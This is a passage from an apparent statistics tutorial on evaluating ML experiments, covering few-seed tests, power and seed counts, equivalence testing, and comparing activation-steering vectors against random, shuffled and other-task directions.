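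A t-test can give much smaller p-values than the sign-flip test. For differences of 4, 5 and 9, the t-test gives 0.059, and for 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 it gives 0.0001, while the sign-flip test gives 0.25 for both. The t-test can do this because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, in which values far from the average are very rare. This assumption is often reasonable, but three differences are too few to check it, and a very small p-value from three seeds comes mostly from it.

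In a pilot experiment with three paired seeds, Afrin and Shihab (2026, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*) compared a language model trained on examples that judge models disagreed about with one trained on randomly chosen examples. The first model scored higher in all three pairs, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% t interval for the average difference was −0.023 to 0.069, and a sign-flip test gave p = 0.25. They conclude that the pilot neither establishes a benefit nor rules out one that would matter in practice.

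Even if five seeds all agree, they are too few to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is a sign-flip test on ranks. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sensor records from people's homes and repeated the training with five seeds. They point out that perfect agreement would give p = 0.0625. They treat agreement between seeds as a consistency check and base their conclusions on a bootstrap over the participants or households, with at least 42 in each group.

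The seeds still matter. The same bootstrap also resamples them, and leaving them out would have made the intervals about a fifth narrower. In one comparison, Mahmood and colleagues got an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075 when they averaged over seeds first, and −0.0031 to 0.0128 when they resampled the seeds. The second interval includes zero, and they reported no effect.

Some steering studies have few seeds but a larger set of other units to test, such as languages. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) selects the worked examples in the prompt and the questions used to build the steering vectors with three seeds. It averages over the seeds and tests the improvement across 12 languages (t = 11.3, p < 0.001). With 12 units, even a sign-flip test can give a p-value as low as 0.0005. The result is good evidence that steering helps across languages, but weaker evidence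 about how much the improvement depends on the draw of examples, because all the languages used the same three seeds.

### From a difference to a number of seeds

Being able to reach p < 0.05 is only a minimum requirement. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.80 standard errors, as in the calculation for prompts. Suppose each method has $n$ separate seeds and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs. The difference between the two means then has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Setting the true difference $\delta$ equal to 2.80 times this and solving for $n$ gives

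$$n = 2 \times 2.80^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

seeds per method. With paired seeds, the standard error is $\sigma_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and the number of pairs is

$$n = 2.80^2 \left(\frac{\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 8\left(\frac{\sigma_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

How much pairing reduces the number of seeds depends on how correlated the two methods' scores are across seeds. If the scores are uncorrelated, $\sigma_d$ is 1.41 times $\sigma$, and the two formulas give the same answer despite the 8 in the second. Pairing halves the number when the correlation is 0.5.

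Both formulas use multipliers for large samples, so they give slightly too few seeds. Adding one seed per method to the first result and two pairs to the second roughly corrects this. For very small numbers it is better to use power software based on the noncentral t distribution, which gives these values for 80% power:

| Seeds per method | Smallest detectable difference, separate seeds | Smallest detectable difference, paired seeds |
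|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 SDs of single runs | 3.3 SDs of the differences |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, a comparison with three separate seeds per method can reliably detect a difference of about 12 points, and one with 20 seeds per method can detect a difference of just under 4. Two ways of building a steering vector seldom differ by as much as three standard deviations, so most comparisons with three seeds have low power.

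*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives the same formula for paired seeds and recommends at least 10 seeds, preferably 30. One of its figure captions says that nearly 80 paired seeds can reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, but the formula gives about 200. With 80 seeds, the power would be only about 42%.

In the running example, the differences between A and B have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. By the formula, detecting a true difference of 6 points takes 1.5 pairs, plus two for the correction, which rounds up to four. The exact power is 55% with three pairs and 84% with four. But these figures rely on a standard deviation estimated from only three differences.

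### Why a three-seed pilot is a poor guide

For normally distributed results, the standard deviation estimated from three seeds is between 0.16 and 1.92 times the true one in 95% of pilots. With ten seeds the range is 0.55 to 1.45, and with 20 it is 0.68 to 1.31. The required number of seeds depends on the square of the standard deviation, so when the estimate is less than half the true value, as it is in 22% of three-seed pilots, the formula (before the correction) gives less than a quarter of the seeds needed.

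For A and B, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation of the differences is 1.4 to 17 points. If the true value were 17 points, detecting a 6-point difference would take about 60 pairs instead of four.

In their guide for reinforcement learning, Colas and colleagues worked through a similar case with a pilot of five seeds. They wanted 80% power to detect a difference of 0.9 standard deviations in a one-sided test, which takes 17 seeds per method. If the pilot underestimates both standard deviations by 40%, which is not unusual with five seeds, the calculation gives only seven seeds per method, and the actual power would be below 50%. They recommend using at least 20 seeds for the pilot and then running more seeds than the calculation gives.

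Few researchers will run a 20-seed pilot for a four-seed experiment, but they can estimate the variance between seeds by combining data from several comparisons. A researcher who has tested ten target styles with three seeds each can average the ten variances, and the result is about as precise as an estimate from 21 seeds of one style. This works if the variance is similar for every style. Earlier experiments with the same model and pipeline can also supply an estimate. If neither source is available, the researcher can run as many seeds as the budget allows and report the smallest difference the experiment could reliably have detected.

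### Five seeds, ten seeds

In the same 2018 guide, Colas and colleagues give an example of a difference that five seeds were too few to detect. They compared two versions of a learning algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task. With five seeds each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but Welch's t-test, which allows the two versions to have different standard deviations, gave p = 0.1. They calculated that a test with five seeds had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of the observed size, and that using ten would reduce this to 19%. With ten seeds each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant.

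The guide reports the second p-value as 0.0037, but the averages and standard deviations it prints imply about 0.011, which is also significant. The 51% and 19% figures assume a one-sided test. A two-sided test would need about 13 seeds per method to reach 80% power.

Another example in the guide shows the opposite error. A test found a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two sets of runs of the same algorithm, with five seeds in each set. At the 5% level, this happens in one of every 20 such comparisons on average, even when all the test's assumptions hold.

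Researchers can raise the false-positive rate without noticing. If they test after five seeds and add five more only when the first result isn't significant, the rate rises from 5% to about 8%. It is better to choose the number of seeds in advance, or to use a stricter threshold for each test.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) recommended at least ten runs for small reasoning benchmarks. They ran nine models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. The variation was largest on sets with only 30 or 40 problems. With 30 problems, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. Many published improvements to a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell within the range of scores that the original model reached with different seeds.

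Hochlehnert and colleagues' seeds changed only the answers that the models sampled, so their recommendation of ten seeds applies to repeated evaluation and not to variation between training runs. They used three seeds for their largest benchmark, which has 500 problems. Even ten runs of each model aren't always enough, since they can reliably detect a difference of about 7 points when the standard deviation is 5 points, but only a difference of about 20 points when it is 15.

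### Significant results that are too large

Low power also makes the significant results misleading. Suppose A is truly better by 3 points and the standard error is known to be 2.5. An observed difference is significant only if it is at least 4.9 points, so every significant result in A's favour overstates the advantage by at least 63%. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will not see the estimates that were close to 3 points.

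Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, measured this effect in simulated clinical trials. The true difference between the two groups was half a standard deviation, and they varied the power by changing the group sizes. The last two columns cover significant results with the correct sign.

| Power | Average significant estimate, relative to the true difference | Within 25% of the true difference | More than twice the true difference |
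|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.13 | 65% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.41 | 37% | 5% |
| 30% | 1.78 | 4% | 25% |
| 10% | 2.86 | 0.4% | 92% |

With 10% power, 5.5% of the significant results also pointed in the wrong direction.

With only three or five seeds, a t-test can be significant because the observed difference is too large or because the observed standard deviation is too small, as it often is with so few seeds. Jaksic and colleagues found that, at 10% power, smaller samples exaggerated the raw difference less but exaggerated Cohen's d (the difference divided by the standard deviation) much more. In their smallest samples, the average significant d was 11 times its true value, while the raw difference was about twice its true value.

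With three paired seeds and normally distributed differences, the power is about 30% if the true difference is 1.4 standard deviations. Significant results then overstate the raw difference by about 23% on average, but they overstate the standardised difference almost fourfold. When three seeds give a significant result, it is usually because their differences happened to fall close together, which makes the method look much more consistent than it is. This is a good reason to report few-seed differences in the metric's own units, such as percentage points, and to be sceptical of a very large Cohen's d.

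### A difference shown, a small difference shown, or neither

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two methods are equally good, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. To claim that they are practically the same, a researcher has to show that any difference is smaller than a margin that would matter, such as 2 points. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls this margin the smallest effect size of interest and says that researchers should choose and justify it before they see the data.

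The standard equivalence test is two one-sided tests, or TOST. With a margin of 2 points, one test checks whether the data rule out a true difference of −2 or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out +2 or higher. The researcher claims equivalence only if the data rule out both at the 5% level. If the true difference is outside the margin, the researcher would claim equivalence only if one of the tests wrongly ruled that difference out, which happens at most 5% of the time.

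Each one-sided test leaves out 5% at one end, so the procedure is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes this check for comparisons across seeds and recommends reporting the interval with the margin, so that readers who would have chosen another margin can draw their own conclusion. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* uses the 95% interval, which is stricter.

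Suppose a difference of less than 2 points between A and B wouldn't matter. The table shows the actual result and three invented ones. In all four, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

| Paired seeds | Mean difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (actual) | 6.0 | −0.6 to 12.6 | 1.5 to 10.5 | Nothing settled |
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.1 to 7.9 | 4.5 to 7.5 | A is better, by enough to matter |
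| 10 | 0.3 | −1.6 to 2.2 | −1.2 to 1.8 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| 40 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.3 to 1.7 | A is better, but not by enough to matter |

In the actual experiment, the 95% interval includes zero, so the data don't show a difference by the usual standard. The 90% interval extends far beyond 2 points, so they don't show equivalence either. The 90% interval does exclude zero, which corresponds to p = 0.03 in a one-sided test, but a researcher could use that p-value only if they had committed in advance to testing whether A is better than B, not the reverse. The data do make an advantage of more than 10.5 points for A implausible.

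Showing that two methods are equivalent within some margin takes about as many seeds as detecting a difference of that size. If A and B were equally good, the researcher would need about 17 paired seeds for an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 2 points. With three separate seeds per method, the 90% interval extends 1.7 pooled standard deviations (a measure that combines the spread of both methods' runs) to each side, even if the observed difference is zero. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), which trains models of droplet shapes with three seeds each, says that three seeds can establish that there is no large effect, but not that there is no effect. This is fair if "large" means roughly two standard deviations or more.

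### Choosing the margin

The margin is often the weakest part of an equivalence claim. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tests whether a small neural network reads a property better than a linear probe. It averages results across seeds within each of ten models and treats the models as the independent units. Its equivalence margin is 0.03 on a correlation scale, twice the tolerance it uses to decide when scores at neighbouring top layers are practically the same. Basing the margin on a tolerance already in use is better than picking a round number.

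An equivalence margin can also be too wide for the question. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), on when language models should use tools instead of reasoning at length, tests for equivalence within 5 percentage points. The paper acknowledges that one of the explanations it examines would predict an effect as small as 5 points. Two conditions could therefore pass the test even if that explanation were correct.

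Some researchers calculate the margin from the results, as the smallest margin that contains the 90% interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the margins exclusion bounds, because the data rule out larger effects but don't show that smaller ones are negligible. For one replication the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, which the paper treats as inconclusive. By the same method, the bound for A and B would be 10.5 points, which is too large to call the two steering methods equivalent.

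Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that many different vectors steer a model in the same way, so a vector that works need not be the direction the model itself uses. To test this, they added random perpendicular directions to a steering vector and compared the modified vectors' effects with the original's on 100 prompts. They treated a Cohen's d below 0.2 as equivalence, and with ten random directions the average d met this threshold for all ten combinations of trait and model.

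To show equivalence, the interval has to be below the 0.2 margin as well as the average. Based on the reported averages and standard deviations, the 90% t interval stays below 0.2 in seven of the ten cases and reaches 0.21 or 0.22 in the other three, so the claim mostly holds up. Part of the measured d is probably noise, because with 100 independent replies per vector, two identical vectors would have an average absolute d of about 0.11. In a further test with 50 random directions, the average d was between 0.24 and 0.29 in three of the ten cases. Venkatesh and Kurapath still count these three as equivalent because effects of that size are small, but the averages are above their own margin, so they don't show equivalence.

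### When the effect is very large

A very large effect often doesn't need many seeds. Suppose that steering raises a model's refusal rate from 5% to 80% on each of three seeds, and that runs usually vary by a few points. The permutation test gives p = 0.10, as it would whenever the two groups don't overlap, but it would be silly to doubt that steering had an effect. In Wong's less extreme comparison of AI agents with and without memory, the averages differed by more than four standard deviations, about twice the smallest difference that five seeds per condition can reliably detect.

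The argument works best when the usual variation is known from other experiments. A difference judged only against the spread of the same three runs may look large because that spread is small by chance. With three separate seeds per method, two equally good methods will differ by at least two pooled standard deviations about 7% of the time, and by at least three about 2% of the time. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* calls a difference significant when it exceeds two pooled standard deviations. With three seeds, this rule is slightly more lenient than a 5% t-test but much stricter than comparing averages. The paper reports that several apparently decisive single-seed differences failed it.

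The spread can also be small because little varied between runs. *The Deterministic Horizon* reports a Cohen's d above 30 for one comparison in every model, but warns against interpreting it as an ordinary effect size because the three runs differed only through small inconsistencies on the model provider's servers. A steering experiment that reuses one vector and one set of prompts under greedy decoding could produce a similarly large and uninformative value.

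Three seeds are too few to show how often a method fails, so even if the effect is clearly large on those three, the average effect over many seeds could be much smaller.

The reply also applies to fewer papers than it might seem. Effects are often very large when steering is compared with no steering, but usually not when two steering methods are compared. A's lead of 6 points is about two pooled standard deviations, and a test with three separate seeds per method would miss a difference of that size more often than not. When each run takes little compute, there is little reason to stop at three. A fourth separate seed for each method lowers the smallest possible p-value from 0.10 to 0.029.

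## Measuring steering effects against random directions

When steering raises a model's refusal rate from 5% to 80%, the added vector has changed the model's behaviour, but its direction may not be the reason. Adding any vector to the activations disturbs the calculations in later layers, and a long enough vector changes the output whichever way it points. A badly disturbed model may refuse more often, agree more often or favour the first option in a list. A researcher who compares the steered model only with the unsteered one includes these changes in the measured effect. To find out how much of that effect depends on the direction, the researcher also has to steer the model in random directions.

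### What a random push can do

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on story writing. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relations between characters, and used the probe's weights as a vector to steer OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model. At each steering strength, the model wrote 100 stories with the vector, 100 with the vector reversed, 100 with a random direction of the same length and 100 without steering, using the same seeds each time. A second language model then listed the main events and marked the social ones.

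At the second-highest strength, the random direction lowered the average share of social events by 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −11.2 to −1.9. At twice that strength, it lowered the share by 7.8 points. This affects how the steering vector's own results look:

| Steering | Change compared with no steering | Change compared with the random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Towards social events | +17.1 points | +23.7 points |
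| Away from social events | −24.4 points | −17.8 points |

The vector seems better at removing social events than at adding them when compared with no steering, but better at adding them when compared with the random direction.

But this was only one random direction, and another might have raised the share of social events. The interval of −11.2 to −1.9 reflects variation across stories but not across directions. Jung and colleagues call a single direction a limited control.

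Averaging over many random directions shows more clearly how much of a steering effect an arbitrary direction would produce. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a steering vector to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. On 128 test items, it raised the logit of the desired answer relative to the other answer by 4.23 on average. They also steered the model in 320 random directions, each at a strength that disrupted unrelated text about as much as the steering vector did. These raised the relative logit by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the steering vector's effect.

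### Ranking the steering vector among random directions

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the steering vector, the layer, the strength and the token positions.
2. Draw $B$ random directions. Drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero makes every direction equally likely.
3. Rescale each random direction to the length of the steering vector.
4. Steer the model with each one and score it on the same items, with the same sampling seeds.
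5. Count how many of the random scores are at least as large as the steering vector's score.

The Monte Carlo p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random scores at least as large}}{B + 1}$$

Each 1 in the formula counts the steering vector itself. If the steering vector were just another random direction, each of the $B + 1$ directions would be equally likely to have the highest score, so it would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. Without the 1s, p would be zero whenever no random direction scored as high as the steering vector, which no finite number of draws can justify.

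With $B$ random directions, the smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(B+1)$. One direction can't give a p-value below 0.5, and five can't give one below about 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 directions, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. These numbers apply when the vector is supposed to raise the score. If a change either way would count as a finding, the researcher should double the p-value, and reaching 0.05 then takes at least 39 directions.

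With 19 random directions, the fewest that can give p = 0.05, the test misses that threshold if even one of them does as well as the steering vector. A steering vector that does better than 97% of all possible random directions has only a 56% chance of beating all 19. With 99 random directions, up to four can do as well as the steering vector without pushing p above 0.05, so its chance of reaching the threshold rises to 82%.

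Testing several hypotheses also takes more random directions. Luo and colleagues wanted to compare their vector with three kinds of random direction at the 1% level, using the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 100 directions of each kind, the corrected p-value could not fall below 3/101, or about 0.03, so they increased the number to 320. Jung and colleagues ran into the same limit in a bootstrap analysis of their probes. With 1,300 tests, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.00004. That would have taken 25,999 resamples, but they used 10,000, which can't give a p-value below 0.0001. They noted that no effect, however large, could have been significant, and drew no conclusion from the lack of significance.

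The same count can be used to test parts of a model. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) identified four attention connections that seemed to carry out a step of a calculation. Disabling these four damaged that step more than disabling a random set of four did in 99.6% of 1,000 draws, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005.

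### What each comparison rules out

A small p-value means that the steering vector stands out from one particular kind of direction. Different kinds rule out different explanations:

| Comparison direction | How to make it | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | Rescale a random direction to the steering vector's length | Any push of this length has the effect |
| Equal disruption | Adjust a random direction's strength until it changes unrelated outputs as much | Any push that disrupts the model this much has the effect |
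| Main directions of variation | Mix at random the few directions along which activations vary most | Any push along these directions has the effect |
| Shuffled labels | Rebuild the vector after swapping the two members of each contrasting pair with probability one half | The same examples and procedure have the effect whatever the labels |
| Other concepts | Build a vector in the same way for another behaviour or task | Any meaningful direction has the effect |

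Matching the length is easy, but two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Matching the disruption deals with this. Luo and colleagues measured disruption by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the steered model's probabilities for the next token differ from the unsteered model's. For a small push of strength $c$ along $v$, it is approximately

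$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\,v^{\top} F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction. They chose $c$ for every direction, including the steering vector, so that the divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11. The prompts for this step must not be the ones that measure the behaviour, or the adjustment could hide the effect under study.

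Both kinds of comparison are limited because they only compare the steering vector with directions that have almost nothing to do with it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to any given vector. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between a random direction and a given vector has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, or about 0.016 with 4,096 dimensions.

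Shuffled labels have the opposite problem, because the shuffled directions can still contain the concept. Random swaps tend to cancel the pairs' differences, which makes their average much shorter, but rescaling it to the original length undoes the shortening. If all pairs differed in exactly the same way, every shuffled average would be a multiple of that one difference, and after rescaling it would equal either the steering vector or its reverse. About half of the shuffled directions would then tie with the steering vector, even though the vector captured the concept perfectly.

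Real pairs are less uniform, but the problem remains. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine between shuffled directions and the steering vector is approximately

$$A = \frac{\text{root mean square of the pair differences along the steering vector}}{\text{root mean square length of the pair differences}}$$

The number of pairs doesn't appear in $A$, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. In the main experiment, $A$ was 0.61. The measured standard deviation was 0.58, about 40 times the value for random directions. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5.

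None of the 320 equal-disruption directions matched the steering vector, nor did any of 320 mixtures of the eight main directions of variation. Four of the 320 shuffled directions did, which gives p = 5/321, or 0.016, above the 1% level that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. All four had cosines of at least 0.80 with the steering vector, so they were nearly copies of it. The result is weak evidence that the labels don't matter. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing $A$ and the cosines with any such comparison. Both can be calculated from the saved activations without running the model again.

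A good steering vector can still pass a test against random directions. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues used 999 directions of each kind. Vectors that made Qwen3-14B and a DeepSeek model continue English text in French outperformed all three kinds at the 1% significance level. For the shuffles in this experiment, Luo and colleagues swapped exactly half of the pairs in each block of 16.

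### Contrastive activation addition in four models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used three kinds of comparison on a larger scale. Raj built contrastive activation addition vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose layers and strengths on one set of questions, then tested the resulting 109 settings on new questions. The score was the change in the probability of the intended answer, where each question had two possible answers. Raj compared each setting with 20 directions of each kind.

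| Direction | Average gain | Settings in which the steering vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.124 | |
| Equal length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Equal disruption | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |

The averages for all three kinds are close to zero, so steering in an arbitrary direction seldom helped on these questions. Shuffled directions had almost the same average as random ones of equal length, but the last column shows that the steering vector stood out from the shuffled directions much less often, and in only 17 of 32 settings for Llama 3.1. This is probably because some shuffled directions are still partly aligned with the steering vector and others point away from it, so their scores average out to about zero but spread widely.

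With only 20 directions, the 97.5th percentile is a rough threshold. Under the most common definition, it lies about halfway between the highest and second-highest of the 20 scores. A steering vector that was no better than those 20 directions would exceed it between 5% and 10% of the time, not 2.5%. Raj therefore treats these counts as descriptive, not as significance tests. Chance would account for perhaps five to ten of the 109 settings, far fewer than the 79 to 105 observed. But the settings aren't independent, because they apply only 28 vectors, one for each behaviour in each model, at various strengths and in both directions.

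### Directions for other tasks

Shih and colleagues found that a vector for a different task worked as well as the vector for the intended one in one of two models. They studied function vectors, which average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a task. The task was putting verbs into the past tense for Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish for Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts contained ten examples with the answers mixed up, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The researchers added the task's function vector and measured how much this raised the log probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. They divided the gain by the gain from a reference method that copied activations from a prompt with correct examples into every remaining layer.

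| Direction, all of equal length | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | 0.54 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.82 (0.60 to 1.08) |
| Different task | 0.67 (0.51 to 0.84) | −0.03 (−0.27 to 0.19) |
| Random | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.27) | −0.32 (−0.50 to −0.17) |

In Llama, only the intended task's vector helped. In Qwen, that vector clearly beat the random direction, but the other task's vector did at least as well. Comparing the intended vector with only a random direction would have made the effect in Qwen look specific to the task. Some property that the two vectors share, and that a random direction mostly lacks, may be enough to restore the right answer in Qwen.

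The table includes only one other task and one random direction for each model. The 95% intervals come from resampling the 64 test prompts, so they don't measure how much results vary between random directions. To claim that a vector is specific to its concept, a researcher should try several other concepts, preferably including closely related ones.

### Two measures of effect size

The Monte Carlo p-value says little about the size of an effect. With 99 random directions, a steering vector that narrowly beats them all has p = 0.01, and so does one that beats them by 50 points. Researchers use two measures of size:

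$$\text{points above the random mean} = T - \bar{T}_{\text{rand}}$$

$$z = \frac{T - \bar{T}_{\text{rand}}}{s_{\text{rand}}}$$

Here $T$ is the steering vector's score, and $\bar{T}_{\text{rand}}$ and $s_{\text{rand}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random directions' scores.

In the running example, the model answered 62% of prompts in the target style when steered with the vector from method A's first seed. Suppose it does so on 20% of prompts without steering, and on 26% on average with random directions, with a standard deviation of 4 points across those directions. The vector's score is then 42 points above no steering and 36 points above the random mean, or 9 standard deviations ($z = 9$). If the standard deviation were 1 point, $z$ would be 36, and if it were 0.4 points, $z$ would be 90, although the vector would be no more useful.

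Extreme values of $z$ occur in practice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. They removed a direction from the activations, instead of adding one, and measured how much more this hurt spatial tasks than logic tasks. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the effect was 262.5 standard deviations above the mean of 22 random directions, with a 95% interval for the effect of 92 to 118 points. If the random directions averaged about zero, their standard deviation was only 0.4 points, or one question in a test of 250, so they changed hardly any answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large value to this small variance and treat it only as a sign that the direction passed the test.

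They define the p-value as the share of random directions that do at least as well, which here is zero out of 22. Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator gives 1/23, or 0.043. Another of their models has a $z$ of 48.8, but this is based on only five random directions, so the corrected p-value can't be lower than 1/6, or 0.17.

A standard deviation from a few directions is as unreliable as one from a few seeds. If random scores are normally distributed and the true $z$ is 9, an unlucky or lucky estimate of the standard deviation can change it a lot:

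| Random directions | Range of the calculated z in 95% of experiments | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 to 26 | 25% |
| 20 | 6.8 to 13 | 4% |
| 100 | 7.9 to 10.5 | 1% |

These figures leave out the smaller error in the random mean.

Converting $z$ into a p-value can also be misleading. In a stricter test of a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues matched 20 random directions to the real one by how much activation they removed. The real direction had an effect of 15.2 points, compared with −1.9 ± 3.6 for the random ones, so $z$ is 4.8, which gives p < 0.0001 under a normal distribution. Ranking the real direction against the 20 random ones can't give a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048. The smaller value depends on assuming normality, as does a t-test on three seeds.

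The number of dimensions also affects $z$. Suppose the effect of a small push is proportional to its cosine with the most effective direction. Random directions have cosines with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a vector with cosine $c$ lies $c\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations above their mean. With 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 gives a $z$ of 19, so a two-digit $z$ doesn't necessarily mean that a researcher has found the best direction, or even a very good one. Strong pushes don't follow this rule closely. Judging by the mean and 95th percentile that Luo and colleagues report, their vector was only about 4 standard deviations above the equal-disruption directions.

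As with few-seed differences, reporting a steering effect in the metric's own units is safer. Reporting $z$ as well is useful if the number of random directions and the standard deviation of their effects appear next to it.

### Spread between random directions and spread between seeds

A claim about method A still requires several seeds, because the standard deviation of the random scores measures how much arbitrary directions differ from one another, not how much the method's vectors differ when the researcher draws new contrasting examples.

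Method A's mean over three seeds is 66, with a standard error of 2.3 points. If 19 random directions average 26 with a standard deviation of 4, their mean has a standard error of 0.9. The method is then 40 points above the random mean, and the standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{\text{seed}}}{S} + \frac{s^2_{\text{rand}}}{B}} = \sqrt{\frac{16}{3} + \frac{16}{19}} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

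Most of the standard error comes from the three seeds, so testing 1,000 random directions instead of 19 would lower it only to 2.3 points. With the Welch–Satterthwaite degrees of freedom, the t multiplier is about 3.4, so the 95% interval extends 8.5 points to each side.

P-values from several seeds are not independent if every seed's vector is compared with the same random directions. If three vectors all beat the same 19 random directions, each has p = 0.05, but an unusually weak set of directions would make all three look good. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this by drawing new random directions for each seed.

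Some published intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of random directions. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average effect of five random directions of equal length from each steering effect. Their main result is 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale (95% interval 4.59 to 4.67), averaged over four models with three steering vectors each. They computed the interval by resampling test items, treating the five directions as fixed. If the effects of random directions had a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of the 12 cases, and each case had its own five directions, the choice of directions alone would add about ±0.13, three times the reported ±0.04. An effect of 4.63 would still be clearly distinguishable from zero, but a difference of 0.1 between two methods would not.

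Random directions rarely help decide whether method A is better than method B. Subtracting the same random mean from both scores leaves A's 6-point lead and its uncertainty unchanged. The exception is when A's vectors are longer than B's. Suppose random directions as long as A's vectors score 30%, while those as long as B's score 25%. Subtracting these baselines reduces A's lead from 6 points to 1, so most of the original lead came from A's longer vectors.

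### What beating random directions does not prove

A steering vector that beats every random direction may not be the only one that works, or even close to the best. Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 of their comparison directions by cosine with the steering vector. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73% of the steering vector's effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. Many quite different vectors would therefore have beaten the random directions too. These averages mix three kinds of direction and cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

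The vector may also control something other than the intended concept. Gao and colleagues built vectors to change whether a model classified a behaviour as taboo, normal or expected, always using A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. The vectors usually raised the original letter for the intended label more than its new letter. After subtracting the effect of random directions, the advantage of the original letters was between 3.00 and 4.13 under all five new assignments, while the advantage of the intended labels ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Comparing the vectors with random directions couldn't reveal this problem, because random directions favour neither the letter nor the label. On another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, the vectors followed the labels more than the letters.

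Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with vectors for reducing sycophancy. They tested two models and scored each in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered that score when the user was right. The steering seems to have made the models disagree with users in general. Testing each fact with both a mistaken user and a correct one reveals this, but requires twice as many prompts.

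A vector can also steer a model successfully without imitating what the model does by itself. The function vectors Shih and colleagues used were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations on correct and mixed-up examples in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shortened the vectors to the length of that difference, the effect fell from 0.54 to 0.007 in Qwen and from 0.82 to 0.017 in Llama. Copying the model's own activations from a correct prompt into the same layer also had almost no effect. Llama's vector was specific to its task, but it didn't recreate the state that layer is normally in when the model performs the task.

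A good average can hide bad results on some items. Luo and colleagues also ranked their steering vector's effects on the 128 items and looked at the seventh-lowest. It was −1.5, so the vector moved the model clearly in the wrong direction on at least seven items. By this measure, the vector was no better than any of the three kinds of comparison direction, although they caution that they don't know the test's power.

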